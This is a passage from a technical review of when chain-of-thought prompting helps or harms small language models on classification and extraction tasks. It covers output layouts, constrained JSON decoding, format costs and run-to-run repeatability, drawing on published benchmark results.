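| Nemotron-9B | 10.1 | 54.4 | 20.3 | 20.1 |

Qwen3-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

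Most of the gain on contracts came from Nemotron-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nemotron and Llama scored below the 33.3% expected from guessing when they answered directly. Nemotron often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and reasoning seems to have fixed much of that problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku also produced many unreadable answers on this task. The other six models, which already handled the format, averaged 68.3% with direct answers and 68.6% with reasoning.

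Vaddi attributes the loss on holdings to long reasoning disrupting the choice of an answer and to models losing track of the multiple-choice format. The scoring program might be responsible instead. It first checked whether the output exactly matched a label, then searched for a label anywhere in the text, ignoring case, and took the first one it found. A chain that discusses the options in order mentions A first, so the program could record A even if the chain's final answer was C. Depending on how it matched words, it might also have counted the article "a" as option A.

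The correct answers are spread evenly over the five options, so a program that always recorded A would be right about 20% of the time. Suppose that reasoning did no harm at all, but the program misread a share *m* of the chains in this way. For Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 64.9% with direct answers, accuracy would be

64.9(1 − *m*) + 20*m*

This equals the observed 27.7% when *m* is 0.83, so misreading five chains in six would explain the whole 37-point loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, misreading one chain in five would be enough to explain the loss.

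The token limit could have made this worse. Vaddi allowed 512 tokens for each response with reasoning. A chain that was cut off before its conclusion would still contain an option letter, and the program would record it as an answer. The rate of unreadable outputs can't rule out either problem. It was zero for Qwen2.5-7B on the holdings, but almost any chain about five lettered options contains something the program would accept.

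The same flaw might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on the holdings when most of the other models got worse. Its direct score was 34.3%, while a model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7%. Perhaps Haiku added explanations to its direct answers, and the program misread them.

None of this shows that the chains were sound. Someone with the saved outputs could settle whether a scoring error caused the 16-point loss by counting how often the program recorded A, or by scoring the last label in each response instead of the first. Until then, the loss is weak evidence that reasoning harms this kind of task. A scoring error of this size is possible, since in Verma's arithmetic results one scoring rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 36 points on identical outputs.

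### Clinical text

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, ran a much larger comparison, with 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks used text from health records, case reports and online consultations, and included classifying notes, picking out disease and drug names, assigning medical codes and answering questions. Each model ran at a temperature of zero and answered once with a prompt that forbade explanation and once with a prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis first.

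With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) did not improve, and nearly all of those did worse. Most of the losses were modest. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.1 points, Ministral-8B lost 4.5 and Gemma-2-9B lost 5.1. Among the small models, BioMistral-7B, a medical model, lost the most, at 9.6 points.

Wu and colleagues also report that scores fell more for weaker models. This holds in percentage terms, with an average loss of 9.9% of the score in the weakest fifth of models and 5.8% in the strongest. In points, the weakest fifth lost less, about 1.7 on average compared with 2.4 for the strongest. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. The only three gains above one point came from Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so small size alone doesn't explain the losses.

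The team sorted each model's answers by chain length and found that the loss from reasoning grew with length. Long chains tend to accompany hard inputs, but the pattern remained when the team compared reasoned and direct answers to the same inputs. Losses were smaller when a chain mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. This is a correlation, and a chain that stays close to the record may be a sign that the case was easy to understand. These analyses also used mostly large models.

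A separate model checked the chains from three difficult diagnosis and prediction tasks for unsupported claims. It found them in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in about a quarter of those from two general models with around 70 billion parameters. Some chains treated a patient's past illness as a current one. A model can make the same kind of error with a support ticket, for instance if the customer mentions a refund for an earlier order.

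The study's main weakness is that its overall score averages very different tasks, which may hide gains on some of them. Some of the loss may also come from formatting errors. One analysis included only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with reasoning, which suggests that others fell short. However, the result doesn't depend on one particular wording, because five differently worded pairs of prompts all produced a loss in the four large models that the team retested.

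### Extracting names and facts

An extraction stage has to find every item that belongs in the record and leave out everything else. Lu and Huo (2025), in *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, had models list the people, organisations and places in financial news. They used three prompts: a direct one, one with five worked examples, and one with the same five examples rewritten to include reasoning. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each type of name is:

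| Model | Direct | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.96 | 77.43 | 80.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.39 | 76.55 | 74.94 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash-8B | 74.34 | 80.59 | 80.16 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both prompts contain examples. Reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 2.7 points, lowered Llama's by 1.6 and made little difference to Gemini's. Lu and Huo noticed that the Llama models often over-analysed the text and tagged words that only implied a name, for example labelling "Google Maps" as an organisation because Google makes it.

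However, the reasoning in this test's examples only listed the people, then the organisations, then the places, before repeating those lists as the answer. The result may be due more to writing the answer twice than to reasoning.

Models also tend to include too much in legal extraction. *ContractEval* (2025) reports that thinking mode made Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters score lower on F1 at finding the relevant clauses in a contract, although the wording of their answers often overlapped more with the correct text. The paper suggests that the models over-explained or added irrelevant clauses.

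Reasoning may help more when a model's main error is leaving items out. In *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), thinking mode raised Qwen 3.5 Plus's F1 from 74.6 to 81.3 on extracting product attributes from a single image, mostly by raising recall from 70.5% to 79.7%. When the attributes were spread over several images, recall was slightly better with thinking mode off. Qwen 3.5 Plus isn't a small model, and reading images differs from reading tickets, so this is only weak evidence of what a small text model would do.

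More direct evidence comes from *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* (O'Brien Del Campo, Lituiev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to extract 12 facts about a blood cancer, such as the date of diagnosis and whether the patient could have a transplant. They ran the models with and without chain-of-thought prompts, and adjusted the prompts for each fact on a separate set of notes.

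Both the larger model and the chain-of-thought prompts helped more with facts that were harder to extract. The team judged difficulty partly by how well two human readers agreed with the final label. A builder can measure human agreement before running any model. Reasoning probably adds little if two members of staff always copy the same order number from a ticket, but it may be worth trying if they often disagree about a customer's deadline. However, the statistical analysis pooled both model sizes, and the choice of prompt had the least significant effect of the four factors in the analysis.

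Developers can also train a small model to reason about extraction. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed two other extraction models after it was trained on chains of thought about names in text. The gain came from this training rather than from a prompt.

### Worked examples without reasoning

A builder who wants better labels can also put a few solved cases in the prompt and still ask for a direct answer, which keeps the output short. Guo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using four examples. These are its macro-F1 scores:

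| Task | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, four examples | Reasoning, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78.28 | 83.92 | 86.04 | 84.99 |
| Question types | 81.82 | 75.96 | 78.33 | 85.92 |
| Film reviews | 92.94 | 90.62 | 93.81 | 92.77 |
| Irony | 44.02 | 66.07 | 60.65 | 78.17 |
| Sarcasm | 31.97 | 52.99 | 42.30 | 63.13 |

Examples alone brought the average to 72.2, close to the 73.9 from reasoning alone. Using both brought it to 81.0. The examples also reversed the effect of reasoning on two tasks. On news topics, reasoning gained 5.6 points without examples but lost 1.1 with them. On question types, it lost 5.9 points without examples but gained 7.6 with them. The question-type result fits the idea that the model had been reasoning well enough about the questions but didn't know the labeling convention. The reversals also mean that a builder who tests reasoning before adding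 examples may have to test it again afterwards.

In the legal study, Vaddi found that prompting with three examples was the most consistent method tested. It raised average accuracy over the three tasks only slightly, from 38.5% to 39.7%. Some models did worse, including Llama-3.2-3B, whose score on the holdings task fell from 57.7% to 48.2%. But the method needs no room for a chain of thought, and it doesn't fill the output with labels that a program could misread.

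If a stage does one narrow job and the builder has labelled data, fine-tuning may work better than either method. In Lu and Huo's test, BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, scored 87.4 after training on financial news, higher than any of the prompted models. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) got their best results extracting facts about historical figures by training Qwen3-8B on only 100 samples.

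### What separates the tasks that gain

The evidence best supports the view that chain-of-thought prompting helps when a task has intermediate results that the model can write down and use. This would explain the large gains on arithmetic and logic, and it predicts gains on classification tasks that apply an explicit rule. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* describes one such task, in which the label depends on rules about how tumours have changed. On 142 reports, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 72% with a direct prompt and 81% with reasoning and voting over several chains. The test didn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting, and the model was large.

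The number of labels is a less reliable guide. Huang and Wang (2026) compared thinking mode on and off in *Task Complexity Matters*, using film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five, and online comments with 27 emotions. They conclude that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of labels grows, as Nadgir and colleagues' theory of chains would predict.

The results for their four small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) hardly support this. Without examples, thinking mode changed their average score by −0.2 points with two labels, −3.0 with five and +0.1 with 27. On the 27-label emotion task, three of the four gained 1 to 3 points, but the smallest lost 6. The clear gains on that task, 6.5 to 16 points, came from models with at least 14 billion parameters. The three datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels may not explain the differences.

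Medical coding is another reason for doubt, since it has far more than 27 labels. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), thinking mode didn't improve Qwen3 models' accuracy at assigning codes to German tumour diagnoses, and often lowered it. It also made them more than 100 times slower. Coding a diagnosis depends mainly on knowing the code, which a model can't work out in steps.

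Huang and Wang read the outputs and found a plausible reason for losses on easy tasks. Given a clearly positive film review, a model in thinking mode often looked for minor complaints, such as a weak subplot, and sometimes changed its verdict because of them. Similarly, a model reasoning about the ticket for order 48213 might give too much weight to the sentence about money back. Nobody has measured how much of the loss in small models comes from this.

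The most consistent sign that a small model will gain a lot from chain-of-thought prompting is that it does poorly when answering directly, as with sarcasm and contracts. But it may do poorly because it needs to work something out, because it is biased towards one label, or because it gets the format wrong. Reasoning might help with all three, while a few examples or a clearer format might fix the last two for less money. A very low score also has more room to rise than to fall, so poor direct answers would be somewhat linked to large gains even if the reasoning were mediocre.

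For tasks without explicit steps, the idea that reasoning fails when labels depend on convention is a guess based on a few published errors and one model's results with four examples. The shop could easily test it by adding a one-sentence definition of each category to both of its prompts. If the idea is right, any loss from reasoning should shrink.

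## Where the reasoning goes when the output must be machine-readable

When a pipeline stage prompts a model to reason before giving a label, the code that reads the output needs only the label. The builder therefore has to decide where in the output to put the reasoning. That placement determines whether the reasoning can affect the label and how the stage fails when the model makes a formatting mistake.

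### Four layouts for the category stage

Suppose the category stage has to return JSON. One layout puts the label first and the reason after it:

```
{"category": "refund",
 "reason": "The customer wants their money back by Friday."}
```

The model picks `refund` before it writes the reason, so the reason can't affect the label, which is in effect a direct answer. The label then shapes the reason, so a wrong label tends to come with a plausible justification. This layout seldom causes parsing errors, but it can mislead a builder who reads the `reason` field and assumes that the model generated its reasoning before the label.

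One exception is a model with its thinking mode on, which may reason before it starts the record. Another is the diffusion language model, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026). It doesn't have to settle its tokens from left to right, so its reasoning can follow a different order from its text.

For an ordinary model, swapping the two fields is enough to let the reasoning count:

```
{"reason": "The parcel is two weeks late. The customer asks where it
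 is, and wants a refund only if nobody finds it by Friday.",
 "category": "order_tracking"}
```

The label now depends on both the ticket and the reason. But the chain has to fit inside a JSON string, where every quotation mark and line break needs a backslash. If the model quotes the customer and omits one backslash, the code can't read the record, even if the label is correct. If the chain reaches the token limit, the record has no label and no closing brace.

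The model can also reason in ordinary text and write a short record at the end:

```
The parcel is two weeks late and the tracking page has not changed.
The customer asks where it is. The refund is only a fallback.
{"category": "order_tracking"}
```

The label depends on the same things as before, and the reasoning no longer has to be escaped with backslashes. But the code now has to find the record, and it should take the last one in the output because the model may write a draft record while it reasons. If the model runs out of tokens while reasoning, it still produces no label. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that vision-language models gave noisier, harder-to-parse output when they explained before answering, and that fine-tuning removed most of the parsing errors.

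The fourth layout uses two calls. The first call reasons and answers in prose, with no mention of JSON:

```
The parcel is two weeks late and the customer asks where it is.
This is a question about order tracking.
```

The second call receives that text with an instruction to convert it, and returns only the record:

```
{"category": "order_tracking"}
```

The final label depends on the first reply, and on the ticket if the builder includes it in the second prompt. Leaving the ticket out makes the second call less likely to work out a new answer, but gives it no basis for choosing a label if the first reply ended without a clear choice. The second call can also copy the answer wrongly, and it adds delay and cost. If the first reply reliably ends in a fixed line such as "Category: order_tracking", ordinary code can build the record and the second call is unnecessary.

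### Letting a framework add the reasoning field

Some frameworks handle this for the builder. In DSPy, an open-source Python framework for building pipelines, the builder declares a stage's inputs and outputs by name, and the framework writes the prompt and reads the reply:

```
classify = dspy.ChainOfThought("ticket, facts -> category")
result = classify(ticket=ticket, facts=facts)
reply = draft(ticket=ticket, facts=facts, category=result.category)
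```

`ChainOfThought` adds a `reasoning` output field before `category`, so the model writes its reasoning before the label. DSPy then splits the reply into its fields. The builder can log `result.reasoning`, but the drafting stage doesn't receive it because the last line passes on only `result.category`. The builder could just as easily pass on the reasoning too. Replacing `ChainOfThought` with `Predict` gives the direct version of the same stage, so the two are easy to compare.

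### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Asking for JSON doesn't guarantee it. Constrained decoding does, as long as the model has room to finish. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1:

p_C(token) = p(token) / *Z* if the schema allows the token, and 0 if it doesn't

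*Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model is about to start its reply, with a probability of 0.6 for "The" and 0.3 for an opening brace. The schema allows only the brace, so its probability becomes 1. The field name follows in the same way. Then the model reaches the label. Treating each label as one token, with invented numbers:

| Label | Model's probability | After masking |
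|---|---|---|
| `delivery` | 0.40 | 0 |
| `order_tracking` | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| `refund` | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| `complaint` | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The model's most probable label isn't on the shop's list, so *Z* is 0.60 and the lost probability is shared among the other labels in proportion to their original probabilities. Here the mask turns a likely parse failure into a likely correct answer. If the probabilities for `refund` and `order_tracking` were swapped, the record would still be valid, but the label would probably be wrong.

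Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking an answer can't make it less accurate if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the schema allows the correct answer. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability the model gave to all allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. The proof doesn't cover masking the reasoning itself. If a schema requires a brace as the first token, the model can't write any reasoning before the record, which could make the answer more or less accurate.

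A valid record can also contain a wrong answer that no schema would catch. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. When JSON was only requested in the prompt, every record was valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, every record was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the record had the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar would have accepted the record.

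Masking alone shouldn't cause a drop like that, because by Nguyen and colleagues' proof it should not have changed records that the model was already writing validly and correctly. Something else probably changed, such as the field order or the spacing the decoder allowed. Of the 104 failures with the schema enforced, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error, which looks more like a fault in how the system handled that field than a general loss of ability. Ray doesn't trace the cause.

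In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or filling in a schema. Enforcing the schema made every output valid and raised the content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.77 to 0.99 with one of two decoders. Two of the models had been writing prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema called for a number, and constrained decoding eliminated this error.

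The mask couldn't fix a missing step. One task needed two function calls, a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema required only one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under the mask, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body. Each model produced one output for each of the 14 tasks, so a single task changes its validity rate by 7 points. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the kinds of failure are clear.

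### Whether the instruction or the decoder does the harm

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the argument about whether required output formats harm reasoning. It compared free text, formats requested in the prompt, JSON mode (a setting that makes a service return JSON), and two calls, the first to answer in free text and the second to convert the answer to the required format. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Two calls did nearly as well as free text for most models.

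Some of the worst results came from the order of the output fields. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field in every response. The model answered before reasoning, so the comparison with free text measured the loss of chain-of-thought reasoning as well as the effect of JSON. On classification tasks, where reasoning matters less, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

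Kurt also pointed out in *Say What You Mean* that the format instruction in the Llama prompt he examined for JSON mode was "You must use the tool", with no mention of JSON, any particular tool or the fields. He reran the same model with an example of the required record in the prompt. On the last-letter task, it scored 73% when the prompt only requested JSON and 77% when the decoder enforced it. The rerun is good evidence that enforcing a format needn't hurt. It is weaker evidence that enforcement helps, because the difference is six answers out of 150 and Kurt's company, .txt, develops constrained-decoding software.

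Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two possible causes. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, hard science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the decoder enforcing the format as well. The formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. These are the averages for three models under 10 billion parameters, with accuracy in per cent and changes in points:

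| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from the instruction to use a format. When they tested the two causes directly, asking for a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered them by another 1.6. Enforcement had a larger effect in some cases. It nearly doubled the loss for Olmo 3 7B, and it raised the loss from 11.9 points to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B writing JSON on MATH-500.

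The models probably lost accuracy because they reasoned less. Structured outputs were shorter than free-text ones 71% of the time, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text were wrong in a structured format. Some of those would have changed even without the new format, because the team sampled at a temperature of 1 and took one output per question.

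Having the model reason in one call and format its answer in a second removed the loss. With two calls, the three models in the table averaged about 2 points above their free-text accuracy, perhaps because the second call turned some unclear replies into definite answers. Across all six models, two calls significantly improved on one call in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in 2. Turning on a thinking mode helped about as often but did worse in 11.

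Nguyen and colleagues came to a more favourable view of constrained decoding in October 2026. They ran ten open models on the same prompts with and without a constraint, with thinking modes off and up to 600 tokens for reasoning on the standard tasks. They tested three of the four layouts, leaving out the one with the answer first. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in per cent, without the constraint and then with it:

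| Model | Reason field, then answer field | Free reasoning, then JSON | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 → 63.4 | 68.8 → 75.8 | 72.9 → 74.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7 → 77.1 | 78.8 → 82.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 → 88.3 | 85.8 → 89.7 | 86.0 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 → 71.8 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 → 90.9 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 88.8 → 90.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 86.7 | 82.9 → 86.7 | 83.6 → 84.4 |

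The constraint helped every time in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Their results differ from Lee and colleagues' largely because Lee and colleagues used content scoring, while Nguyen and colleagues used strict scoring, which rejected even valid JSON if it was inside a Markdown code fence. Gemma 2 9B scored zero without the constraint because almost none of its records passed, though many might have passed if a line of code had stripped the fences.

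Neither rule is right for every pipeline. In Lee and colleagues' test, 36% of SmolLM3-3B's outputs were valid without enforcement and 86% were valid with it, while its accuracy under content scoring was about the same (39.5% and 38.1%). Enforcement would probably have helped a lot in a pipeline that accepts only valid records, which could have used at most 36% of the unconstrained outputs.

In the constrained results on GSM8K, free reasoning followed by JSON matched or beat the other layouts for all six models. The method lets the model write freely until it produces the token that would end its reply or reaches the length limit, then turns the constraint on. A chain that runs too long can therefore still end in a label, though one based on unfinished reasoning. The two-call results depend on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which did the formatting, so a pipeline with only small models may do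 worse.

Layout mattered far more on the last-letter task. With the constraint on, Llama 3 8B scored 2% with its reasoning inside the JSON and 71% with free reasoning first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON, scoring 80% compared with 76%, so a builder can't assume that every model has trouble reasoning there.

The constraint helped on that task partly because Nguyen and colleagues' schema included information about the answer, which had to be exactly four letters long. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint made it write "oyaa". When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, enforcing JSON alone gained nothing, while the four-letter rule gained 17.4 points. The shop's list of four categories is the same kind of rule, but it may not gain as much. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted four models to "Positive"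 or "Negative" on film reviews, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, most likely because the models were already using those words.

### Models under 3 billion parameters

Ray's main experiment covers the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B each solved 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, letter-joining, object tracking, logic and tool use. The enforced schema had room for an answer and no reasoning. The averages, in per cent, were:

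| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct answer, in any output | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Correct answer the program could use | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong answer in a valid record | 49.5 | 88.9 |

Ray emphasises the fall in correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the share of correct answers that a pipeline could use hardly changed. The pipeline did become much less likely to detect failures. Code can reject an invalid record and try again, or send the ticket to a member of staff, but it can't tell when a valid record contains the wrong category.

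The arithmetic results suggest why the answers got worse. When the prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it, the models got 32.2% of these problems right, but gave a correct answer in a form the program could use for only 3.3%. So about nine in ten of the correct answers came in outputs that broke the required format. Perhaps the models were writing out their working, and the answer-only schema prevented that. If so, much of what Ray calls a constraint tax is the usual drop in accuracy when models answer without reasoning.

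A smaller test by Ray, with four models and about 400 outputs per layout, supports this. When the record held only an answer, 26.8% of outputs were correct. This rose to 36.5% with a reason field before the answer, and to 40.7% when the models reasoned freely before formatting the answer. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B was so bad at producing JSON on request that enforcing the schema raised its share of usable correct answers by about 16 points, while both Qwen models did worse. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo report that across 11 models, base models often improved under constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned ones often did worse on tasks that involve generating text.

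### Token limits and large schemas

Two of the 2026 studies report conflicting results for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Lee and colleagues found that it lost no accuracy on MATH-500 when it answered in JSON. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested it on 100 problems from the hardest level of the same collection, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 52.5% with JSON.

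The token limit explains most of this. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. Haiku scored 81.7% with 4,096 tokens and 84.0% with 8,192, the limit Lee and colleagues used. As with the small code models that ran out of tokens, a builder who looked only at accuracy would have blamed the reasoning or the format instead of the limit.

The size of the schema explains much of the remaining difference. Fan's main schema had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Its instructions took 1,774 characters. With a schema of only one reasoning field and an answer, Haiku scored 90.3% even under the tighter limit, slightly more than the 86.0% it scored without JSON in the same set of runs.

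GPT-4o-mini shows that a large schema can do harm without any truncation. It fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, no response hit the limit, and raising the limit barely helped. Fan also asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, and the model scored 53.7%. The longer instructions therefore account for about 9 of the 28 points, and writing the analysis as JSON for about 19. In a separate set of runs, the model's accuracy fell steadily as the schema grew:

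| What GPT-4o-mini had to write | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning, no JSON | 59.0 |
| One reasoning field and an answer | 58.3 |
| Structured steps and an answer | 47.1 |
| The full schema | 36.3 |

Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models near the limit of their ability do worse. The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially scored about the same with and without the full schema, but when Fan later repeated the full-schema test, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its other results held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, but it could also mean that the large schema hurts strong models too.

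GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% when it reasoned freely and then wrote the full record in the same response, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once and 59.6% with no JSON. Fan, Ray, Lee and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues disagree about how much harm the decoder does, but in all four studies, small or weaker models usually did better when they reasoned before writing in the required format.

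These studies mostly used problems that need several steps. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, Fan found that JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Fan also reports that *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The category stage is probably closer to these cases than to competition mathematics, so a reason field inside a small record may be good enough.

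### Prompts that ask for the conclusion first

A correct layout can still fail if another line in the prompt works against it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found such a case in March 2026 in an interview-coaching product that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model. The test question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

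The model answered correctly in all 100 runs when a 10-line prompt told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo then put the same four steps into the product's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames style rules such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion before the four steps. One reply from the product began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the steps, which showed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. A program that read the first verdict would have recorded the wrong answer.

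That reply may not be typical. With the profile that scored zero, none of the 20 replies mentioned the key point, that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. Jo tested only one question and didn't remove the style rules one at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answering first from the effects of length and the rest of the prompt.

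The shop could easily run into the same problem. Its style guide for customer replies might sensibly require answering the question in the first sentence. If a developer pastes the guide into a prompt shared by every stage, the category stage may start giving its label before its reasoning. The guide belongs only in the drafting stage's prompt. To check the category stage, the builder can run it with its full production prompt and look at where the first label appears in each output.

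## Whether reasoning makes outputs more repeatable

Adding a chain of thought can make a stage's outputs more repeatable or less. Published results are mixed, partly because researchers use "consistency" for three different measures.

### Three measures of repeatability

A builder can estimate run-to-run agreement on a single input, such as a ticket, by running the stage on it several times and counting how many pairs of runs give the same label. The spread of total accuracy is the standard deviation of the score when the stage goes through the same whole test set several times. Sensitivity to wording is how much the answers or the score change when someone rephrases the prompt without changing its meaning.

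A stage can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the category stage labels ten tickets twice, getting tickets 3 and 7 wrong in one run and tickets 5 and 9 wrong in the other. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread in accuracy is zero, but four of the ten tickets get different labels in the two runs.

A larger test set hides these changes even better. If the stage has the same probability *p* of labelling each of *N* tickets correctly, and the tickets are independent, the standard deviation of its total accuracy is

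√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With *p* = 0.8 and 1,000 tickets, this is 1.3 points. If only two labels are possible, two runs agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of tickets, so about a third of the tickets change label between runs while the total hardly changes.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs chose the same option. These are their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of exam questions from MMLU, in per cent:

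| Temperature | Accuracy | Consistent answers | Consistently right | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.5 | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 63.4 | 62 | 49 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 61.6 | 50 | 43 | 7 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the model had no consistent answer to 38% of the questions. However, the standard deviation of total accuracy was 0.4 points or less at every temperature, so the scores alone would have made the model look very stable.

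Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable at no extra cost, whether they are right or wrong. When the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.3, the share of questions the model consistently got right rose by 15 points, and so did the share it consistently got wrong. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did much better, answering 96% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.7.

These were direct answers, because the prompt asked for a letter first and an explanation afterwards, and in most runs the software cut the reply off after three tokens. The study therefore shows how unstable a small model can be without reasoning, but not whether chain-of-thought prompting would help.

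### What a chain does to agreement

A chain of thought gives two runs many more chances to diverge than a short label does. If two runs that have matched so far choose the same next token 99% of the time, they will produce identical four-token labels 96% of the time but identical 70-token chains only 49% of the time.

Run-to-run agreement depends only on how the probability is divided among the final answers, so different chains that end in the same label still count as agreeing. Suppose the category stage answers directly and labels the ticket about order 48213 as `order_tracking` 60% of the time and `refund` 40%. Two runs then agree 52% of the time. If reasoning leads it to treat the refund as conditional and the split becomes 90 to 10, agreement rises to 82%.

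Reasoning can also make answers less repeatable on a ticket that the stage already handles well. If a direct prompt gives the right label 95% of the time, two runs agree about 90% of the time. If reasoning sometimes puts too much weight on the sentence about money back, the split might change to 80 to 20, and agreement would fall to 68%. The effect on repeatability should therefore depend on whether reasoning settles a question or raises doubts about an easy one.

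### A benchmark and a clinical study that disagree

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times each. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. The six tasks were arithmetic puzzles, Python functions, questions from HotpotQA, university science problems, very hard expert questions and Shakespearean sonnets. These are the results for three of the methods, including self-consistency, a vote over several chains:

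| Method | Average score | Run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.134 | 3.91 |
| One chain of thought | 0.279 | 2.71 |
| Self-consistency | 0.227 | 8.11 |

Run noise is a version of the spread of total accuracy. For each run, the team took the score *x* on a task, subtracted the mean *μ* of all the scores on that task, and divided by their standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

This puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale. A method's run noise is the variance of its *z* values over repeated runs of each task, averaged over all tasks. A method whose score on each task never changed between runs would have a run noise of zero.

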